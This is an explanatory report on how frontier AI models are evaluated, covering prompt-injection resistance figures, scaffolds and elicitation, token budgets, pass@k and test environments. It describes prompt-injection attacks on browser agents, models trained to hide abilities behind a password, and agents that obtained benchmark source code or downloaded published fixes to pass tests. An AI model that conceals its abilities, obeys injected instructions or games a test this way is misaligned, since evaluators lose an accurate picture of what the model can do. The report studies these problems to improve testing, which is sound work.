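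The attack success rate can also be low because the agent does little useful work. An agent that refuses to read any email would resist every attack hidden in one. For this reason, He and colleagues also measure how often the agent completes the user's task, both with and without an attack. Shi and colleagues add that a model may resist an attack only because it is bad at following instructions. In that case, a more capable successor could be easier to hijack.

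Developers sometimes accept a slightly higher attack success rate to reduce false alarms. In February, Anthropic replaced its browser safeguards with new ones that produced 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. In tests of Opus 4.6 without its reasoning mode, attacks succeeded in three of 389 scenarios (0.77%) with the new safeguards and one (0.26%) with the old ones. This difference is too small to show that the new safeguards are weaker.

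### What different developers disclose

Developers test prompt injection in such different ways that their headline figures are rarely comparable. VentureBeat compared what four of them had published by the end of May 2026:

| Developer | Where it tested | Attacker | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Opus 4.8) | Coding, browser, graphical interface, other tools | Automated attackers, professionals and a public bounty | Rates by setting, with and without safeguards; in the browser, 31.5% of attempts without and 0.5% with |
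| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Connections to outside services | Known attacks | A robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better |
| Google (Gemini 3) | No setting given | None given | "Increased resistance", with no rate |
| Meta (safeguards for open models) | A public benchmark, AgentDojo | The benchmark's attacks | 17.6% without safeguards, 1.75% with them |

Anthropic's 31.5% comes from the hardest test, though it looks like the worst result in the table. OpenAI's score looks excellent but covers only known attacks in one setting. It had also fallen from 0.998 for an earlier model. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, the failure rate had risen from 0.2% to 3.7%, a large change that is easy to miss when both scores are close to 1. Google had published more about its methods in the paper by Shi and colleagues, but that paper covers older models, so a buyer can't use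 it to judge how well the current one resists attack.

A shared benchmark helps with some of this. In the September results from Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 1.0% of cases against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic excluded from its report the models targeted in the competitions that supplied the attacks, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. The comparison is still limited because Anthropic doesn't know which extra safeguards the other companies had switched on, and a fixed list of attacks can't show which model would best resist an attacker who adapts.

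Buyers also need to know which safeguards come with the version they're buying. VentureBeat points out that the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 applies to Anthropic's own browser products. A company that builds its own browser agent with direct access to the model doesn't get those safeguards, so the 31.5% is more relevant until the company has added and tested its own safeguards.

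## Deciding on tools, scaffold and elicitation effort

People testing a capability have to decide how much effort to put into eliciting it, just as people testing a safeguard decide how hard to attack it. They choose the model's tools and scaffold, and how long to spend finding out why it fails. Google's Project Naptime showed in 2024 that a model with a low score could score much higher with a new scaffold. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 provided further examples in 2026.

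### A low score that two settings overturned

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score reflects how many levels a player completes and how many actions this takes compared with first-time human players. When the benchmark came out in March, its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.5%.

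By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled the company because the model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff read the model's attempts and found that the benchmark's scaffold discarded its private reasoning after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the scaffold dropped the oldest part of this history once it passed 175,000 characters.

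OpenAI changed the scaffold to keep the model's reasoning and to summarise old material instead of dropping it. On the 25 public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI had a stake in this result, but ARC Prize later found an even larger effect with a newer model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds on unpublished games. The standard scaffold carries forward only whatever notes the model writes. The other uses the memory features that the developer designed for the model. For OpenAI, these are the same two features as in July.

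| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort seems to matter a great deal with the standard scaffold, but it hardly matters with OpenAI's memory features. The small differences in the last column may be chance, since ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. A tester who used only the standard scaffold would have underestimated the model and overestimated how much it depends on reasoning effort.

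### Tracing a jump from 30% to 100%

NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that its agent system AVO "elevates Claude Opus 5 from a 30% model baseline to 100%" on ARC-AGI-3. AVO keeps a lasting memory of earlier work, and a supervisor program redirects the model when it gets stuck.

The two percentages come from different tests. The 30% comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The foundation had little time before the model's release and tested it only at high reasoning effort. Its leaderboard also uses unpublished games, whereas AVO played the 25 public ones at a different reasoning setting. NVIDIA lists most of these differences in the body of its announcement and warns that the numbers do not directly measure AVO's contribution, although the subtitle suggests that they do.

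NVIDIA's result shows that Opus 5 can complete all 25 public games in a suitable system, so the 30% score doesn't mean the model can't solve such games. But we don't know that AVO accounts for the whole 70-point difference, because no one has changed only the scaffold while keeping the model, games and settings the same.

### A procedure for elicitation

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats elicitation as an experiment, in which testers adjust the test step by step and record what each adjustment does. Its July 2026 guidance and the AI Security Institute's protocol overlap enough to combine into one procedure:

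1. Decide whether the aim is best performance or typical use, and write this down before testing. For misuse risks, the institute also considers which attackers it is worried about, since they differ in skill, knowledge and computing power.
2. Split the tasks into three groups with no overlap. As a starting point, the network suggests two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. Testers should not look at the final group while they are tuning.
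3. Run a simple version of the test on a few tasks to get a baseline. If the model does much worse than in its developer's published results, check for a faulty installation or a service provider running a degraded version.
4. Read the failed runs on the tuning tasks and work out why each one failed.
5. Fix what can be fixed. Log each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score, including changes that didn't help.
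6. Stop according to a rule set beforehand, then run the final tasks and report that score.

The network wrote its guidance for automated tests that use existing question sets. It considers many of the practices suitable for agents too, but refers testers to other sources on designing scaffolds and isolated environments.

The split in step 2 makes the final score less precise. A benchmark of 100 tasks would leave about 25 for the final score, and a result of 50% on 25 tasks has a margin of error of about 20 points in either direction. The network's percentages are only a rule of thumb, because tuning depends on the number of tasks rather than their share. A tester with 2,000 tasks could tune on 200 and keep the rest for the final score.

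Step 4 requires the most judgment, because failures with different causes need different treatment. Some are spurious, meaning they come from the setup and reveal little about the model's ability. For example, the scaffold may cut off the end of the instructions, or a tool may crash. The lost reasoning in ARC-AGI-3 is arguably another example. Testers should fix spurious failures even when they appear in the final run.

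Other failures are real, such as when a model misunderstands a technical idea or loses track of something it read earlier. Testers should try to fix these on the tuning tasks, but count any that remain in the final run as failures.

Some changes also help with some tasks but hurt with others. An instruction to check every step may prevent mistakes in short tasks but use up the token budget in long ones. Testers can correct such failures case by case, or use the tuning tasks to choose one setting and accept the failures it causes. They should decide which approach to take before the final run, because otherwise they may excuse only the failures they want to.

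Repairs during the final run can also bias the score. If testers rerun failed attempts but never successful ones, luck alone will push the score up. An inflated score is tolerable when testers claim that a model can't do a task, because it makes that claim harder to defend, but not when they claim that the model can.

The rule in step 6 might be to stop once testers have dealt with the five most common causes of failure. Without such a rule, a developer can stop early when a low score would justify a release, or keep tuning when a high score would help sales. Either way, the published number would be accurate, but readers could not tell that the developer had chosen when to stop.

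### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

No stopping rule can guarantee that there is nothing left to find, because testers normally don't know everything a model can do. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) solved this problem in its experiments by hiding abilities on purpose. The researchers trained language models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring out those abilities without it. Some models had an ordinary password lock, and others had a new kind based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal representations of chosen material.

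The study compared three ways to bring out a model's hidden abilities: prompting, activation steering (altering the model's internal signals while it runs) and fine-tuning (training the model further on examples). On multiple-choice questions, prompting worked on both kinds of model, while steering failed. On writing code, only fine-tuning brought out abilities hidden by the new method. A tester who relied on prompts would therefore have judged such a model correctly on the multiple-choice questions but wrongly reported that it could not write the code.

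The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever testers can do it, and found signs that combining techniques also helps. This is good advice for testing claims that a model lacks an ability, with two reservations. A deliberately locked model may not resemble an ordinary model with an ability that nobody has yet learned to draw out. Fine-tuning can also teach a model a new skill, so success after long training may show how easily someone could add the ability, not that the model already had it. That still matters for safety if the model's weights are downloadable, because anyone can then train it further.

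### Controlled comparisons of scaffolds

To measure the effect of a scaffold, a tester has to hold the model and tasks fixed. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, did this with five models and 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. He registered his hypotheses in advance and planned three attempts at each question with three scaffolds:

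- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which one copy of the model plans, another acts and a third reviews progress.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a full plan without tools and then carries it out.

The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and worst scaffold for each model, in percentage points. Level 2 questions are harder than Level 1.

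| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Opus had the largest gap, on Level 2, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. The smallest gaps in the table could easily be due to chance.

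The 28-point gap is also uncertain because it excludes attempts that a software fault interrupted. If these count as failures, the gap falls to 14 points. The fault occurred when Anthropic's web-fetching tool returned an error that the testing software could not read. Questions that caused such errors may have been harder than average, so excluding them could exaggerate the gap, while counting them all as failures probably understates it.

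Readers also can't credit the whole gap to planning, because the scaffolds had different tools. Starace ran ReAct with its original tools, which included a web browser but no text editor, while the two planning scaffolds had web search and a text editor. In his statistical model, Opus has almost the same advantage over ReAct with either planning scaffold, so the tools those two scaffolds share may explain much of the gap. All five models also ran with their reasoning modes off, so the gaps may be different in normal use.

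Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found much smaller effects in coding. They ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They also repeated many runs unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, and rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%. No scaffold was consistently the best.

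Four of the models also attempted 445 easier tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Qwen3.8-27B had the largest differences, scoring 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. Its answers sometimes hit the limit on output length, and OpenCode did not let the model continue them. That looks like a spurious failure, which a tester who read the failed runs could have found and fixed.

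Sample size also matters. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set. Liu and Han calculate that a 45-task test would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time. Many advertised gains from scaffolds are smaller than that and come from a single run.

The coding results are consistent with those from ARC-AGI-3. All three coding scaffolds let the model run commands and see the results, which is most of what it needs to repair software. The standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold removed reasoning that the model needed to learn a game. A scaffold probably matters most when it withholds something the task requires, and much less when testers swap one adequate scaffold for another. An earlier study cited by Liu and Han fits this explanation. The same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to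 the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Gringras's scaffold that dropped the answer options from safety questions also fits.

### When tuning or tools inflate the score

Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If testers adjust the prompts and scaffold until the model solves particular tasks, its score partly reflects what the testers learned about those tasks. The network calls tuning on the final tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

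The Decoder reports an extreme case on ARC-AGI-3, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had built a scaffold by hand and 0% on an unfamiliar game. A claim that Opus 4.6 "solves ARC-AGI-3 games at 97%" would be accurate for the first game but not the second.

Wu (2026) is unusually open about this problem in *Kepler*. The paper's scaffold has the model write a program that predicts how a game will behave, check it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 5, the scaffold scored 100% on all 25 public games. Wu developed it on the same 25 games, over 330 development and evaluation runs, and states that the result does not establish how it would do on new ones. The score also covers only a final replay, after the agent has explored the game and worked out a solution, whereas the human baseline comes from people playing for the first time.

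Wu also discovered that one earlier perfect run was invalid because the agent had obtained the games' source code. To measure how much the Kepler scaffold contributed, he tried running the model without it, but the agents found enough material on the computer to rebuild it. He therefore has no valid comparison between the model with Kepler and the model alone.

Tools cause a related problem when they give a model access to the answers. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the internet. If testers have the resources, it is better to write new tasks whose answers are not online and leave web access on.

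The simplest check for over-fitting is to compare the tuning score with the final score. If a model gets 90% on the tuning tasks and 60% on the final ones, much of the improvement probably came from fitting the scaffold to the tuning tasks, and the tester should report the 60%. Similarly, before ARC Prize verifies an outside system on ARC-AGI-3, it requires the system's scores on the public and unpublished games to be within 15 points of each other. The public games are harder, so ARC Prize expects the unpublished score to be higher, and a system that does much better on the public games has probably been fitted to them.

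Over-fitting matters less when the claim is that a model can't do something. If testers tune a scaffold on the test tasks themselves and the model still fails, that is stronger evidence of inability than a failure after little tuning.

### Identical settings or the best settings for each model?

When testers compare models, they can give every model the same scaffold and settings, or try to find the scaffold and settings that suit each one. *ARC-AGI-3* set out the first approach. Its official leaderboard excluded results from scaffolds built for the benchmark. A separate community leaderboard collected those results, which were unverified by default. The foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the ingenuity of the people who built its scaffold, and the drop from 97.1% to 0% is a good argument for that policy.

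But identical settings can still put some models at a disadvantage. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and sells them that way, so a scaffold that discards this reasoning lowers their scores more than it would for a model that relies less on it. Scores from a shared scaffold therefore reflect both how capable a model is and how well it works with that scaffold.

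Finding the best settings for each model takes work, and testers may not put the same amount into every model. Starace notes that the testing organisation METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and put less effort into the others.

Mixing the two approaches in one comparison is worse than using either alone. After OpenAI's re-test, The Decoder wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The 38.3% came from OpenAI's own test on the public games, with the settings it recommends for its model. The 30.2% came from ARC Prize's leaderboard, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Comparing Claude Opus 5's score with either GPT-5.6 Sol score can't show which model was better at the games when each worked under good conditions.

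François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted part of OpenAI's argument. He thought developers could use general features that are available to all their customers and were not made for the benchmark. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both results with the standard scaffold and results with the developer's own features, and to label each clearly.

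Reporting both scores is better because they have different uses. The 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra is the right number for comparing it with other models in the same minimal scaffold, while the 99.9% is closer to what a customer would get from a product with OpenAI's memory features. The gap between them also shows that any single score for this model depends heavily on the scaffold. A tester who can do only one extra run should therefore use a second scaffold, at least for a few of the tasks.

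Chollet's rule still excludes scaffolds built for one purpose. That is sensible for a benchmark of general intelligence, but it would be a mistake in a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, because a serious attacker would build such a scaffold.

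## Setting the budget of tokens, time and attempts

Every test needs a limit, which testers can set on the tokens a model uses, the minutes it works, the steps it takes or the answers it submits. A model that reaches the limit halfway through a solution gets the same zero as a model that could not start.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much these limits matter by giving models far larger budgets than testers usually allow (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

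### Seven benchmarks with very large budgets

The main experiment covered six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks:

- FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.
- Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many subjects.
- SWE-Bench Pro has changes to make in real software projects.
- TerminalBench has tasks to carry out on a command line.
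- HealthBench Hard has conversations about health, which a judge model marks against doctors' criteria.

McFadyen and colleagues added earlier results from two hacking benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. One benchmark is a set of 71 short challenges, and the other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

Each run in the main experiment had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and each hacking run had 50 or 100 million. When a run exceeded the model's context window, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. Each model had ten runs at every task in the main experiment. In five of them, the scaffold reported whether each answer was right and ended the run at the first correct one. In the other five, it confirmed only that the answer was saved. A run also ended early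 if the model kept submitting the same answer.

### Measuring whether more budget would help

From these runs, McFadyen and colleagues drew a curve for each model and benchmark. For tasks that a model either solves or doesn't, the height of the curve at t tokens is:

S(t) = runs with a correct answer within t tokens ÷ all runs

To find out whether a curve is still rising at the largest budget, or cap, they compared it with the result at half that budget:

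growth at the cap = (S(cap) − S(cap ÷ 2)) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from the last doubling of tokens by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) gives the growth in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model solves 60% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 63% with 10 million, its growth is 3 / 0.3, or about 10 points. They call growth below 1 point weak, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

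This curve can never fall, because a run counts as a success once any of its answers is correct, even if the model later changes that answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

The table compares the usual budget for each benchmark with the study's much larger one. The last column divides each gain by the size of the budget increase, which is a rough calculation from the study's figures.

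| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

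A larger budget seems to matter on the first two benchmarks and hardly at all on the other three, but the budgets grew by very different factors. The curve is most clearly flat on HealthBench, where more than 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing to the scores. On TerminalBench the budget rose by only about a third, and the scores were still climbing nearly as steeply as on FrontierMath. All six models were above the 1-point threshold at the TerminalBench cap, as were all ten models tested on the short hacking challenges at 50 million tokens.

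The "usual" budget is also uncertain. Testers limit SWE-Bench Pro runs to between 50 and 250 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues estimate as anywhere from 473,000 to 16 million tokens. They measured the 0.3-point gain from the top of that range, so a tester who stops after 50 steps may miss much more.

A model can stop improving with a larger budget for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving because it was stuck at an early stage of the attack, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. Testers therefore need to report how far a model got as well as how much a larger budget helped.

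### Why a small budget can hide progress

Suppose an old model solves 30% of tasks with a small budget and 32% with a large one, while a new model solves 40% and 60%. A test with the small budget would show the new model 10 points ahead, but with the large budget it leads by 28 points. The small budget ends the test when the old model has little left to gain but the new model could still solve many more tasks.

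McFadyen and colleagues found this pattern on some benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. Once models had begun to solve tasks, newer ones also gained more from each increase in budget on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the short hacking challenges. On the other three benchmarks they compared this way, the size of the gain depended little on a model's age.

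The newer models' advantage came mostly from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, rather than from using fewer tokens. But they also tended to need fewer tokens before their first successes, so a very small budget could exaggerate their lead by stopping the older models before they had solved anything.

The FrontierMath results are the least certain, because the study used only the 12 public problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points amounts to fewer than one and a half problems per model. Newer models may also have seen these problems in training. More runs don't fix a shortage of problems, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show with a formula from survey statistics. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem, n attempts are worth only

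n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten attempts are worth 1.8, and no number of attempts is worth more than two.

All the runs in the main experiment also used the same simple scaffold. A better one might raise the curves or keep them rising for longer, so even the flat result on HealthBench applies only to this scaffold.

### First answer, any of k, or majority vote

Testers who allow several attempts also have to decide how to count them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. It scored 13% in each run, and 17% when counting every problem it solved in at least one run.

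Suppose a model answers one question ten times. Two answers are correct, five give the same wrong answer, and the other three are wrong in different ways. A tester could report:

- **First answer:** the chance that a single attempt is right is 2 in 10, or 20%.
- **Any of k:** the model succeeds if at least one of k attempts is right. For k = 3, the chance is 53%.
- **Majority vote:** the system returns the most common answer, which here is wrong.

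The 53% comes from the standard formula for "any of k", usually called pass@k, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced for programming tests. If c of n attempts are correct, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten answers, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The tester then averages pass@3 over all the questions. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ gives 49%, but it is biased when the success rate, here 0.2, is estimated from a limited number of attempts.

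The formula requires independent attempts, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against applying it to the separate checks that a single program passes or fails. The formula also wouldn't work for repeated answers within one of McFadyen and colleagues' runs, because the model can see what it has already tried. They used it only for separate runs.

### Someone has to recognise the right answer

Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is the score of a system in which an oracle who already knows the tests picks the best of k answers. One of their models solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems on its first attempt. With 100 attempts at each problem, at least one program passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. When they chose a program without the oracle, by taking the one to which the model had given the highest average probability, it passed for only 44.5%.

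More attempts can widen this gap. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) raised the number of attempts at mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000 with a small Llama model. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When majority voting or a scoring model had to choose the answer, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Bay and Yearick explain that voting stalls because, with enough attempts, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, further attempts make the vote more likely to choose it.

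An automatic checker can replace the oracle, but its mistakes add up. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that if a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability f, these errors lower the success rate over N attempts by at most N × f. With f = 0.1%, the loss is at most 1 percentage point over ten attempts. Over 1,000 attempts the bound reaches 100 points, so it guarantees nothing, and the checker may well accept a wrong answer before a right one appears.

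The judge in a benchmark can cause a similar problem. McFadyen and colleagues split each benchmark's full budget among ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. Compared with a single long run, this raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. They then checked the judge model against two stronger ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, it had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, too few to matter. On HealthBench, its errors were large, but it overrated answers about as often as it underrated them. The researchers argue that such errors cancel out, which would be true of an average, but counting the best of ten runs favours answers that the judge overrated. Some of the 28-point gain on HealthBench could therefore come from the judge's errors.

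"Any of k" is still the right measure for some claims. A programmer with a good set of tests can discard the programs that fail, and an attacker who makes repeated attempts usually knows when one has worked. The measure can also indicate which problems are close to a model's reach. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of FrontierMath's private problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. Doubling the runs from 16 to 32 added only 1.5 percentage points. Epoch AI recommends the 29% figure to anyone who wants to use the model to solve such problems.

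### Telling the model whether it was right

Telling a model whether each answer is right amounts to letting it consult the grader during the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission with this feedback raised scores from about 24% to about 50%, a gain of 25.2 points. Without the feedback, repeated submission raised scores by 9.3 points, to about 33%.

Even the 33% depends on the researchers knowing the correct answers. They counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, without requiring the model to identify which one. A user without the answer key would have to choose among the answers, and would probably do worse.

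Feedback also lets a model succeed by guessing. If a model is told after each attempt whether it was right, it can always answer a five-option multiple-choice question correctly by the fifth attempt. McFadyen and colleagues therefore removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

Feedback had no significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded on FrontierMath, TerminalBench or HealthBench. Models with command-line tools can often test their own work, which may be why feedback helped less on the first two benchmarks.

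Whether a test should give feedback depends on whether the real task does. A model gets feedback on whether it has succeeded when it runs software tests, uses a proof checker or tries to break into a computer system. But a patient with a rare disease can't tell a chatbot which of its 12 suggested diagnoses is correct.

### Two scores for o3 on FrontierMath

An early dispute about budgets concerned o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured its score at about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, notes that both the model and the test had changed between the two results.

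The two results differ in at least four conditions:

| Condition | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A preview version | The released version |
| Computing budget | Not stated, possibly larger | 100,000 tokens per problem |
| Scaffold | OpenAI's own, possibly more powerful | Epoch AI's standard one |
| Problems | 180 | 290 |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives the differences in budget, scaffold and problems as possible explanations. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's test and could not say how much each difference contributed. The change of model is certain. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, and that the preview's level of computing was not available to users.

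The new problems probably don't explain the whole drop. If the larger set contained all 180 of the original problems, a model that solved 25% of those and none of the others would still have scored about 16%. Epoch AI's token limit may not have mattered much either. When Epoch AI later gave GPT-5 ten times as many tokens, the score rose from 25% to 29%, and GPT-5 had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of problems. But o3 may have responded differently to a larger budget, and the preview may have used far more than a million tokens per problem.

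OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, which made people more suspicious of the higher score. Even without any cheating, the known differences in test conditions make the two scores incomparable. The higher score was misleading because a reader in December could reasonably expect to buy a model that scored 25%, but the model OpenAI sold four months later scored 10% in an outside test.

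ARC Prize handled the same preview better. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, it reported 75.7% on its puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1 within a $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, so readers could work out that a tenfold increase in computing added about 5 points. The released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

At high effort, the released model often timed out or failed to respond. It answered 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as failures would lower the score to about 30%. ARC Prize kept both figures off its leaderboard because the puzzles the model answered first tended to be easier. A tester who leaves out timeouts without saying so could make a slow model look much better than it is.

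### Publishing a curve with its cost

Developers still tend to publish a single score per test. OpenAI wrote on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). Readers can't tell from such a score which effort level produced it, or whether a lower level would have done nearly as well. On the same page, OpenAI raised the score of its older GPT-5.6 Sol on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it might reverse the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

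Reports of AI test results often leave out the budget altogether. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 papers, model reports, announcements and leaderboards that covered their benchmarks. They found that 69% omitted the token budget, 77% the time limit, and 46% the number of answers a model could submit.

They recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets. This doesn't have to mean a separate experiment for each budget. A tester can run the model once with a large budget, record when each correct answer arrives, and use those records to estimate the results for smaller budgets. The estimates are approximate because a model that knows it has fewer tokens may work differently, so it is worth testing one smaller budget directly.

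Large runs are the expensive part of testing, but they often cost little compared with what a serious attacker could spend. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for earlier tests on The Last Ones, which used up to 100 million tokens per run. A tester who can't afford large budgets for every task could use them on a random sample of tasks.

Testers should report the curve in prices as well as tokens, because one model's tokens can cost many times as much as another's. In ARC Prize's April 2025 results, o4-mini at medium effort scored 42% on ARC-AGI-1 and o3 at low effort scored 41%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, both scored around 2%, but o4-mini cost $0.23 per task and o3 cost $1.22. Prices change, so testers should date them and keep the token counts.

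Cost still matters when a model's score is close to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which would be 40 of the 41 private problems in the current version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A larger budget could add only one more problem, but a mathematician deciding whether to use the model would want to know whether a solution costs $5 or $5,000.

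With a curve, readers can pick the budget that matches the claim. A customer can look at the success rate for first answers at a price they would pay. Someone judging an inability claim should look at the largest budget tested, count any success that a real attacker could recognise, and check whether the curve is still rising. If it is, the tester can write that the model solved at least that share of the tasks, but not that it can't solve the rest.

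## Building the test environment and judging what carries over to real use

A test environment is everything a model can see or affect during a test, including the files, networks and people it can reach, its instructions, and the consequences of its mistakes. Testers usually simplify the environment so that they can repeat a task many times and score the results automatically. What they leave out can make a model look better or worse than it would in real use.

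| What the test leaves out | How this flatters a model | How this handicaps a model |
|---|---|---|
| Live opponents | Nobody detects the model or shuts it out | Opponents make no mistakes for it to exploit |
| Unclear instructions | It needn't work out what a client really wants | A rigid marking scheme may reject a good alternative |
| Other people | Nobody rejects its work or changes the plan | Nobody answers its questions or helps it past a login |
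| Long duration | Small errors have no time to build up | It can't wait, learn and try again |
| Consequences | Reckless methods cost nothing | Caution earns it nothing |

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks overstate AI capabilities in some cases and understate them in others. If testers can specify a task precisely enough to mark it automatically, developers can train models on very similar tasks, and the score may then overstate what the model can do elsewhere. An agent may also fail at a job it could otherwise do because it meets a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block software), exceeds a request limit, or gets stuck on an awkward button. A person could clear such an obstacle in seconds, but testers can't step in by hand across hundreds of automated runs.

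### A company network with no defenders

The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that McFadyen and colleagues used to study token budgets, is a good example of a simplified environment. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built it and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

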